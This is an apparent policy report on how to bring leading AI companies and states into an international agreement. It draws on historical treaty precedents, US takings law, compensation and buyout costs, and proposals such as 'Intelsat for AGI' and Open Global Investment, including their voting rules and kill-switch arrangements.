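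The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow, so the five did not simply ignore their promise to disarm. But the largest cuts followed the end of the Cold War and needed no pressure from other members of the treaty. After 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, and their main remaining threat was to leave it. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

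### The Security Council veto

In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council power to order sanctions and military action. The United States and the Soviet Union would not join unless they could block such orders, so the UN Charter gave five permanent members a veto over all but procedural decisions. When smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft charter to show them what would happen if they insisted.

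They did get the possibility of a review, since Article 109 allowed the members to hold a conference to reconsider the Charter. If none had met by the tenth annual session of the General Assembly, the question would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority there plus any seven members of the Security Council could then call one. No permanent member could veto the conference, but any changes it proposed would need the approval of all five.

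In 1955 the UN General Assembly voted to hold a conference to review the Charter "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to recommend a date. The committee met for more than a decade without recommending one. A conference had little point, since the five permanent members of the Security Council could reject any change that weakened their position. They have accepted changes that did not threaten it, such as the Council's expansion from 11 members to 15 in 1965.

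The veto has lasted even when its holders declined or were replaced. Britain and France kept theirs after losing their empires. In 1971 the People's Republic of China took over the seat held by the government in Taiwan, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Finke observes that the Charter has no clause for ending the veto. A veto over an AI agreement on these terms could last many decades after its holder lost the lead that justified it.

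### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It did not have the codes to launch them, and keeping them would have been expensive and would have isolated it from both Washington and Moscow. Although this made Ukraine weak as a nuclear power, it had a strong bargaining position as long as the warheads were on its territory.

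Ukraine made two kinds of deal. In one, set out in a January 1994 statement with the United States and Russia, it sent the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations, and the United States paid towards the costs. In the first exchange, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia 100 tonnes of uranium fuel within the same ten months. This deal largely worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

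Russia, Britain and the United States made their political promises in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. They undertook to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also agreed to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The promises had no end date, but there was no penalty for breaking them. American officials called them "assurances" to avoid suggesting that the United States would defend Ukraine.

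Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. In March 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister declined to attend. Russia also vetoed Security Council resolutions about both attacks. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons, but the memorandum did not oblige them to do either.

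Some Ukrainians regret giving up the warheads, though Ukraine may not have been able to gain control of them in time, and Russia might not have let it. But the two deals left Ukraine with different leverage. It received its fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but had none left by the time Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

### The speed of the shift and the means of self-protection

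The cases differ in how quickly relative power changed and in what the party that received the guarantee could do for itself afterwards.

| Case | Privilege or promise | Term | Change in relative power | Able to protect itself at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Majority vote and management for the United States and Comsat | Until new terms, in 1973 | Slow: the American vote fell from 61% to 40% in under nine years | Yes: rockets, traffic and a large market |
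| Baruch Plan | The United States would keep its bombs until controls worked | No date, and never took effect | Fast: its monopoly ended 38 months after the offer | Yes: it kept its bombs |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Larger fleets for the United States and Britain, and a limit on bases for Japan | End of 1936 | Slow during the treaty, faster once it lapsed | The United States yes, Japan only for a few years |
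| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five recognised nuclear powers | 25 years, then indefinite | Mostly slow, apart from the Soviet collapse | Yes: they kept their weapons |
| Security Council veto | Five permanent members | No end date | Slow: Britain and France declined over decades | Yes: they can veto any change |
| Budapest Memorandum | Respect for Ukraine's borders | No end date | Fast: Ukraine lost its warheads within 18 months of the promise | Not without foreign help |

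These six cases cannot show how often such offers succeed. They are famous, and a proposal that a leading state rejected in private would have left few traces. Each outcome had several causes, so no case isolates the effect of a guarantee. Only one of the six, Intelsat, involved a leading company.

The two cases where power changed fastest ended in a refused offer and a broken promise. This fits the theory of commitment problems but only weakly supports it. Russia waited almost 20 years to break its promise to Ukraine, so the speed at which Ukraine disarmed cannot explain the timing. Self-protection explains more, since the states that kept their privileges also kept the rockets, warheads or votes that secured them. None of these leading states gave up its strongest capability, which the host of a joint AI project might have to do if it shared control of its best systems.

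The rule for what happens when members cannot agree also mattered. Under the naval treaty, one unhappy member could end the limits for everyone. Any change to the veto needed the consent of all five holders, so the review clause achieved nothing. Intelsat's rule also favoured the incumbent, since the old terms continued until the members agreed on new ones, but the United States gave way because it needed the others' money, traffic and ground stations. An AI company or state that no longer needed its partners could let the talks drag on. The founders of an AI agreement could guard against this by making the incumbent's privileges lapse on a fixed date, even without a new agreement.

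A leader's willingness to accept such a date may depend on how long it expects its lead to last. In 1964 the State Department expected American leverage to peak within a few years, so it had a reason to trade later influence for early control. In 1946 officials who shared Groves's estimate expected up to 20 years of monopoly and had little reason to promise a date for giving it up. An AI leader could overestimate its lead as they did, and its rivals would not know whether it had done so until the lead had either vanished or become decisive.

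## Compensation and buyouts in law and industry

Money is the guarantee that a company can most easily enforce in court. How much the company can demand depends on what it would receive if the government went ahead without its consent. In the United States, that could be the full market value of the business if the government took it over, but nothing if the government ordered a pause.

### What a seizure costs

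The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court majority explained that when the government takes possession of property, it must pay, however good its reasons.

Just compensation normally means the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If the government takes over a business and keeps it running, it may owe more than the value of the buildings and machines. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government also had to pay for any lasting damage to the laundry's customer routes.

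An AI company's most valuable asset may be its model weights, which it keeps secret. Trade secrets can count as property, according to FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings*, which describes a dispute over data that Monsanto and other pesticide makers submitted to regulators. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 the law specified in advance what officials might disclose, so companies that still chose to apply had no claim.

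Congress could try the same sequence with AI by making developers agree to share their weights with a joint project in return for a licence to train frontier models. This might not work, because in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to extend the pesticide reasoning to raisin growers, whom the government had required to hand over part of their crop in order to sell the rest. The Court held that the growers were entitled to payment, and a developer would argue that it was entitled to payment for its weights too.

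### What a pause costs

Under a pause, the company would keep its weights and chips but would be forbidden to use them in some ways. The US Supreme Court has accepted since 1922 that a regulation can go far enough to be a taking, but it has seldom found that one did.

The U.S. Supreme Court's usual test for whether a regulation requires compensation comes from a 1978 case about Penn Central, the railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal in New York. The city had refused to allow a 53-storey office tower on top of the station. The Court named three considerations: the economic impact on the owner, the extent to which the rule upset "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. Penn Central lost because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station and transfer its building rights to other sites.

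For the first consideration, courts compare what the owner has lost with what it keeps, so the result depends heavily on what they count as the property. A company would argue that the property is one idle data centre, and the government would argue that it is the whole business. Under a pause, OpenAI and Google could both still sell their existing models, but Google could also sell advertising, so it would find it harder to show a serious loss.

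Anyone who invested after limits became likely would have a weaker claim to compensation because they could have expected the limits, though the Supreme Court has rejected the idea that buying property under an existing rule bars every claim. The government's case would also be stronger if a pause applied to all developers and had a safety purpose. FindLaw describes a wartime precedent in which the US government shut nonessential gold mines so that the miners would work elsewhere. The Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation for lost profits.

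An owner does not have to meet the three-part test if a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land. The exception is narrow, since a 95% loss of value does not qualify. In the 1992 case that established it, the Court warned that owners of movable goods, which would include chips, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

*Tahoe-Sierra* is the ruling closest to a pause agreement. A regional agency banned nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months while it worked out a plan to protect Lake Tahoe. The owners argued that any ban on all economic use, however short, was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, six to three, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the ban ended. It also thought a duty to pay would push officials to rush their plans or give up moratoria, and that owners would then hurry to build before a plan took effect.

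The ruling leaves AI companies more room to seek compensation than it first seems to. The owners had abandoned their claim under the Penn Central test, so the Court did not decide it, and the majority thought a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A lower court had rejected the claim partly because people around the lake kept a lot for an average of 25 years before building on it. Companies usually write off AI servers over five or six years, so a 32-month ban would use up about half of a server's life, and the owner could not recover that value. In his dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist compared the building ban to a government lease, for which the government would clearly have to pay, and a data-centre owner could make the same comparison.

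A company would probably win no compensation in court for a pause of a year or two. Its case would be stronger if the pause lasted nearly as long as the useful life of its chips, but the litigation might outlast the pause.

Congress could promise more than the Constitution requires, but a later Congress could repeal the promise, so a contract is safer. In 1989 Congress passed a law that overrode promises regulators had made to investors who rescued failing savings banks. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that Congress had been free to change the law but that the government was liable for damages. A contract of this kind comes about as close to binding a future government as a transition guarantee to an American company can, but it works only for promises that a court can value in dollars.

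### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which people often mention in arguments about government control of AI, no longer includes a power to seize property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president could not easily claim it without Congress, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without congressional authority in 1952. A forced takeover of an AI company would almost certainly need a new law.

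The president can still make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, but only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a government project could monopolise the chips that outside developers need for frontier training, though she notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible. Such a monopoly might be enough to ban that training indirectly.

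In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality depended on exactly what the government demanded, because the statute is ambiguous. Three days after the threat, Hegseth instead designated the company a supply chain risk.

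The act is a poor source of money for a buyout. It allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, but a pause would reduce production. The fund that pays for them can carry over only $750 million a year, and larger purchases need an act of Congress.

Section 708 could be more useful because it protects competitors from antitrust law while they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has initiated. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must first find that no less restrictive alternative could reasonably achieve the agreement's national-defence objective. The second Trump administration has used the section for munitions and nuclear energy. An agreement among AI companies to stop training above a certain size could qualify, although no published court decision shows how far the protection extends.

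Section 708 is also one of the few parts of the act without an expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the rest was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to 11 December, and the president signed it into law in early September. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported at the end of November that lawmakers had not agreed on what would follow. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but limit the priority-contract power to declared emergencies. A plan to control AI through this law would therefore rely on powers that Congress has to renew every few years.

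### Germany's coal and nuclear exits

In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038. The two big operators of lignite (brown coal) plants negotiated fixed sums of up to €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. In return they accepted closing dates for each plant and gave up their right to sue, including in international arbitration. The European Commission questioned whether the sums were too high. In 2024 Germany and the Commission agreed that €1.2 billion of LEAG's money would cover mine restoration and social costs, and that the rest would depend on whether the plants would still have been profitable when they closed.

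For hard coal, the German government held auctions in which operators bid the price they would accept to close. The maximum price fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the last, and operators that held out too long risked compulsory closure without payment. In the first round, in December 2020, operators agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts for an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, or €317 million in all. One of the plants, at Moorburg in Hamburg, had opened only in 2015.

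Payment ended most of the companies' resistance. In 2022 RWE agreed to bring its coal exit forward to 2030 without extra compensation, though it won permission to mine the coal under the village of Lützerath. LEAG kept its 2038 exit date. Opposition in the mining regions continued despite a promise of up to €40 billion in regional aid. The far-right AfD, which opposes the coal exit, has grown stronger there, though for many other reasons too.

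Germany compensated its nuclear operators only after ordering them to close their reactors. In 2010 the government extended the reactors' lives, but in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, it shut eight of them and set closing dates for the other nine. The operators sued. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the exit, but ruled that the companies were owed some compensation for electricity that an earlier agreement had allowed them to generate and that they no longer could, and for investments made during the few months when the extension was in force.

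The German government settled in March 2021 for €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.43 billion and RWE €880 million. In return, the companies dropped all their cases, including Vattenfall's international claim for more than €4 billion. The settlement ended a decade of litigation, but Germany did not need it to close the reactors, because the law already required them to close.

A government that wants to pause AI quickly could follow the nuclear example and argue about compensation afterwards. This works for a rule that inspectors can enforce, but less well for a joint project, which needs the companies' engineers to cooperate.

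### The American tobacco buyout

From 1938 the US government supported tobacco prices by limiting how much each farm could sell. The quotas became valuable property that owners could rent to other growers. By 2004 cigarette makers were buying more foreign leaf, the government had cut the main quotas by about half since the late 1990s, and many growers wanted to be bought out.

Congress abolished the federal tobacco quota system in 2004. Quota owners received $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota and growers received $3, in ten annual instalments from 2005 to 2014. A levy on cigarette makers and importers, capped at about $10.1 billion, funded the payments.

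The tobacco buyout ended the quotas with little resistance. The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007. But the quota holders, like South Africa's National Party, were already in decline, and the payment was worth more to them than a quota that kept shrinking.

The tobacco buyout failed to secure a wider reform. The Senate had voted to combine it with authority for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, but the final law contained only the buyout. Congress did not give the agency that authority until 2009, when both senators from North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state, voted against it. A government that compensates AI companies should put the payment and the limits in the same law, and pay in instalments that stop if a company breaks the limits.

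### What it would cost for AI

Prices for AI companies have moved so fast in 2026 that any estimate depends on the month. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Buying both companies at those valuations would have cost about $1.2 trillion.

By 29 September OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion that day, so the valuation was about 20 times revenue. Reuters had reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. At the same multiple, Anthropic would be worth about $1.3 trillion, and the two companies together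 $2.7 trillion. That total, which excludes Google, Meta and xAI, is more than a third of annual US federal spending.

Compensating the two companies for a year of lost profit would cost far less. If they kept 30% of their revenue as profit, which is probably a high estimate, it would cost about $40 billion. Even that may be too much, because they could keep selling their existing models during a pause and would not have to pay to train new ones.

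Investors would object that they are paying for future profits. If a one-year pause delayed all of those profits by a year, and investors discount the future at 10% a year, the companies would lose about 9% of their value, or $245 billion. The pause would offset some of this loss by keeping rivals from making the companies' existing models obsolete.

A pause on AI training might leave data-centre equipment idle at a cost of some $40 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and, after first-quarter results, planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. If half of the two-year total is AI equipment that loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $115 billion a year. People could still use existing models during a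 pause, so the estimate assumes that only a third of the equipment would stand idle.

| Payment | Rough cost | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full buyout of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.2 trillion at early-2026 prices, $2.7 trillion at September's | Weights, contracts and equipment, but not the staff |
| One year of lost profit on current sales | $40 billion or less | Possibly an end to lawsuits over a one-year pause |
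| One year's delay to all future profits | About $245 billion | A better chance of investors' consent |
| One year of idle training equipment | About $40 billion, or $115 billion if everything stops | Consent from data-centre owners and their lenders |

These figures rest on round assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error that size would not close the gap between the first row and the others. Paying for a pause would cost several times as much as the tobacco buyout. A rich government could afford it, and a levy on AI sales could cover part of the cost, as the levy on cigarette makers did. A full buyout would be among the largest purchases any government has made.

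After a buyout, employees could still leave and found a new company, particularly in California, where most non-compete clauses are void. The government would therefore need to pay them to stay, in addition to paying the shareholders. Founders could replace part of the cash with non-voting equity in a joint project, but recipients would bear the risk that the project earned little.

### Whether compensation rewards having raced

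Economists have long worried that people who expect compensation will invest too much. *Compensation for Takings* (Blume and Rubinfeld, 1984) treats compensation as a kind of public insurance. It is valuable to small owners whose wealth is all in one property and who cannot buy insurance privately, but it also makes owners careless about the risk. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) goes further, arguing that investors should treat a change in the law like any other business risk, such as a new competitor. If the government covers their losses, they ignore the chance that what they build will become useless, and society pays for the waste. Shareholders can protect themselves by holding many different assets.

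Suppose a company can spend $x billion on a data centre that will bring in $20√x billion, unless a pause makes it worthless. If there is a 30% chance of a pause and no compensation, the company maximises its expected profit by spending $49 billion. If the government promises to cover the loss, it maximises profit by spending $100 billion, because it can ignore the risk of a pause.

Compensation only transfers money, so society's expected return is 0.7 × 140 − 49 = $49 billion from the smaller data centre and 0.7 × 200 − 100 = $40 billion from the larger one. Refunding only what the company spent would lead to the same $100 billion investment, since the company would lose nothing in a pause and would plan only for the case without one. Paying for idle data centres at cost would therefore distort investment as much as paying their full value.

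With AI, extra training is wasteful, but the larger problem is that it brings forward the systems that an agreement is meant to control. If only the leading companies get seats, shares or buyouts, a company just outside the group has a reason to do one more large training run to get in. Kaplow's argument also applies to exemptions for what already exists. A pause that let each developer keep whatever it had built by the starting date would encourage all of them to build as much as possible before then.

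The political case for compensation is that reforms often fail unless governments soften the blow for those who lose by them, as Michael Trebilcock, a law and economics scholar, argued in *Dealing with Losers*. International control would cost a few companies and their investors hundreds of billions of dollars, while the benefit of a safer world would be spread over everyone, so the losers have more reason to lobby, sue and finance campaigns. Refusing on principle to compensate them is no use if it prevents an agreement. Blume and Rubinfeld, writing with Perry Shapiro, also noted that a government that pays nothing may take too much property, because it ignores costs that fall on others.

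A payment that does not depend on recent investment avoids much of the conflict. Congress based payments to tobacco owners on their 2002 quota, so they could not increase them by growing more in 2004. Germany's constitutional court protected investments made while the law encouraged them, and Germany's coal auctions offered less to operators who waited. An AI agreement could likewise base payments on computing capacity or revenue at a date before the talks began.

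It is hard to make companies believe in the cut-off. Before an agreement, a government wants them to think that late spending will not be compensated. But if a developer that spent heavily after the cut-off becomes a leader whose consent is essential, the government will be tempted to pay it anyway. This reverses the commitment problem, because the companies doubt the government's promise not to pay.

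There is no good evidence that anyone is building AI data centres today in the hope of compensation, and expected profits are enough to explain the construction. The incentive to build for compensation would appear once governments started to discuss terms seriously, so they would have to announce the cut-off date for compensation before they opened the talks.

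## Plans for a joint AI project

Paying shareholders could settle their claims, but it would leave open who runs frontier AI development afterwards. Several researchers have drafted plans for that. The most detailed is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and comes with a plain-English draft of the treaty. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

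Other plans differ in how much they leave to the companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would keep development in private hands and open ownership to investors everywhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one international laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development anywhere else.

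| Plan | What companies get | What leading states get | For how long | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | A chance of a development contract, and shares without votes | The US gets most of the votes; China gets a share of profits that the others could withdraw | Until five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner | The other founders, through kill switches and split model weights |
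| Open Global Investment | Continued ownership, and protection from seizure | The US keeps its power to tax and regulate; China may buy shares | Until superintelligence | Courts, investors and the countries that host data centres |
| Allied partnership | Profits, and access to the newest chips | The US gets the final say; China gets information about training runs | No end date | Allies, by withdrawing |
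| MAGIC | Nothing | A share of the benefits for every member | No end date | Members, by checking on each other |

### How the votes fall in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Members would fund the project and take a share of its profits. They would need its approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations (FLOP). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later.

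The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. They would divide half of this 10% equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity.

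The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, so it could block them. These include which company develops the AI, what values its models follow, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and any amendment to the treaty.

When every share carries a vote, Washington would need 14.7 points from others to pass a major decision. The nine founders together would have 67%, a third of a point above the threshold, so if all nine agreed they would need no other votes. If one founder with an average holding of just under two points dissented, the rest would need about 1.5 points from outside the group. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it would have only about 24% of the votes. With every other non-founder also on its side, it would have 33%,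 just short of a veto.

These figures change if companies buy the shares, because shares held by companies carry no votes. The draft also leaves unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and many of the countries in good standing would not be members. The table assumes that the project counts only voting shares.

| Who buys the 23% | American share of votes if the reserved 10% votes | American share if it does not |
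|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies buy half | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the last row, the United States could carry every major decision by itself. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen if the reserved shares vote, but only 12 if they do not. This is plausible, since companies have more money available for AI than most governments do. The United States might not have to wait for these purchases, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. Before the first sale, it would hold 52 of the 77 points issued, or 67.5%, and could choose the contractor alone, just as it gained most from Intelsat by controlling the early choice of satellite.

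If company shares instead stayed in the total as permanent abstentions, and companies held all 23%, a major decision would need 66.7 of the 77 percentage points that could be cast. The founders would again have to be nearly unanimous or win over outsiders.

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard that the draft treaty omits. Two-thirds of the founders would also have to agree to a major decision. That means six of the nine, so the Five Eyes would need at least one of the four chip countries, and those four could block a decision by voting together. Without the rule, the four chip countries would hold perhaps seven or eight percent of the votes and could block very little. The omission may be an oversight in a rough draft, but it removes the other founders' main protection if Washington holds two-thirds of the votes.

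### What the companies and Washington would gain

The project would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would make the contract attractive. Companies that did not win it could buy shares, but without votes or a seat on the board. The project would own everything it developed, and transferring the rights to a private company would require a major decision.

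The plan includes no compensation for the models and sales that companies would lose, and no minimum contract length. Comsat, by contrast, had a written guarantee of six years as Intelsat's manager. The draft also invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, and OpenAI was still worth less than that in March 2026.

An international project could make its offer more attractive by restricting less. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that such a project should limit only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. This could help win over industry if developers can separate the two kinds of ability, but it is uncertain whether they can.

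One attraction for Washington is sharing the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the countries that receive the reserved 10% paid nothing and everyone else paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and the buyers of the 23% $256 billion. The other founders' contribution is less than a quarter of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone, so Washington could probably raise that money domestically.

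The allies' chips are harder to replace. The project could give the United States priority access to the best processors and persuade suppliers to expand. Allies could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but he thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was near. He also thinks they need not be very credible, because the plan requires little of Washington.

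Expecting an explosion in AI's abilities would also make going alone more attractive to the United States. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important technology than to expect such an explosion. In that case they would have less to gain by going alone, but their allies would also be less willing to threaten them.

### Locks and switches

The other founders would have safeguards besides their votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its model weights and give each founder one part, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Secret sharing can do this by dividing a decryption key so that any six parts restore it but any five reveal nothing about it.

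This protects a stored model better than a running one. To use a model, a data centre has to hold the unlocked weights in its chips' memory, and half of those chips would be in the United States. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might get a complete copy.

If any founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project. Requiring all nine to agree would let the United States block their use. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject shared switches, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If ownership followed equity, the other eight founders together could destroy less than a quarter of the chips.

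Bostrom describes a way to set how many countries it takes to shut down a joint project's data centres. Each participating country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and they shut down if fewer than a set number arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to shut the data centres down. The United States would need three partners to keep them running.

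*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, concludes that international proposals of this kind depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including hardware that enforces limits and meters that record a chip's use. Until engineers can build these mechanisms and rivals can inspect them, the other founders would rely mainly on their chip exports and the data centres in their own territory.

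### Renegotiating after AGI

MacAskill intends the treaty to be temporary. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who do it now. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft's list of major decisions does not include appointing this committee, so the United States could presumably choose its members. A slow committee would delay the deadline and prolong American control, though not beyond 2045.

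The draft contains no rule for a missed deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's would have, the United States would keep its majority for as long as the talks lasted. Members could also postpone or delete the deadline, because amending the treaty takes only two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders could do this together even if every other country objected, and the United States could do it alone if companies held nearly all the shares on sale.

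Nobody outside the United States would be well placed to insist. The allies would have the most leverage before AGI, when the project needed their engineers, lithography machines and memory chips. AGI, as MacAskill defines it, would do the engineers' work more cheaply. Five years later, the United States might also have used it to build much of the chip supply chain at home, although factories take years to build and nobody knows how much AI would speed up construction. The kill switches would work on the project's own data centres, but not on any that the United States had built elsewhere in breach of the treaty.

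Washington renegotiated Intelsat while it still needed its partners. Five years after AGI, it might need them less than ever.

Holding the talks earlier would help. Another note in Forethought's series proposes an international convention when AI first crosses agreed capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems ahead. US partners would still have something to withhold, but a month is very little time compared with the 27 months that talks on a permanent Intelsat took.

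The founders could write the later terms into the original treaty instead of leaving them to future talks. For example, the American share of votes could fall to 40% on a fixed date unless two-thirds of the founders agreed otherwise. The United States could still refuse to comply, but it would have to break the treaty openly, whereas under the present draft it could keep control by letting the negotiations fail.

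### Open Global Investment

Bostrom thinks a new international body would take years to set up and that today's AI companies and their investors would resist it. He would instead rely on existing company law and property rights, which many powerful people want to keep. One or more AI companies would sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and their citizens, and the host government would regulate them. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several.

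In the single-company version, investors around the world could buy into a listed American firm, which he calls AGI Corp. Governments could help it lead by subsidising it, denying rivals chips and letting it buy competitors. A foreign country might own up to about 20% of the company. Different classes of share could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, with the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders and other key parties.

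A large stake might bring little control. In Bostrom's illustrative example, one share in a thousand carries 1,000 votes and the rest carry one each. The holders of 0.1% of the shares would then have just over half the votes, and a foreign state with 20% of the shares, all carrying one vote each, would have about 10%.

Of the four plans, this one gives today's leading companies the most. They would keep their businesses, and Washington would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force out their foreign shareholders. Bostrom suggests several ways to make the promise believable. Congress could put it into law, and treaties could repeat it. The company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, where the American government could not easily seize them, and foreign countries could hold the kind of kill switches described above. Above all, influential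 Americans would own shares, so they would have personal reasons to oppose a seizure. Multinational companies in unstable countries take on prominent local families as partners for the same reason.

The tactic would protect foreign shareholders less well than American ones. American owners would lose if Washington seized the company, but they might gain if it cancelled only the foreigners' shares. Before investing a large sum in AGI Corp, Beijing would consider that Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022. An American committee that reviews foreign investment can also block such a purchase or limit the buyer's votes, so China would first need a special exemption.

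The plan also requires very little in return. It would not stop China from developing AI itself, and Bostrom accepts that a rival might continue its own programme even after investing heavily in the American one, because Washington could still refuse to sell it the best systems. He argues that countries willing to close their national programmes for a joint project might do so for AGI Corp, though he concedes that they might prefer a government-run body. If so, the plan would need an additional agreement between Washington and Beijing, and the shares would give them only a modest incentive to reach it.

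Bostrom gives no end date for his model, but he intends it for the period before full superintelligence and expects people to rethink governance after that with the help of advanced AI. The guarantee could therefore run out just when an AI company became most valuable. An investor who bought shares to secure a place in the world after superintelligence would have a claim under rules that Bostrom expects to change.

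### The fairness objection

Critics object that the plan would give the founders and early investors of AI companies an enormous windfall for work that the critics believe has made human extinction more likely. One critic turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger. Anthropic's value has since risen several hundredfold, and under the plan the government would promise not to take the gains of those who did invest.

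Defenders reply that people invested money and time under the existing rules, so confiscating the proceeds afterwards would need a special justification. Governments could still tax the proceeds. An extra ten percentage points of tax on gains above $1 trillion, for instance, would fit the plan, but a rate close to 100% would amount to the confiscation the plan is meant to rule out.

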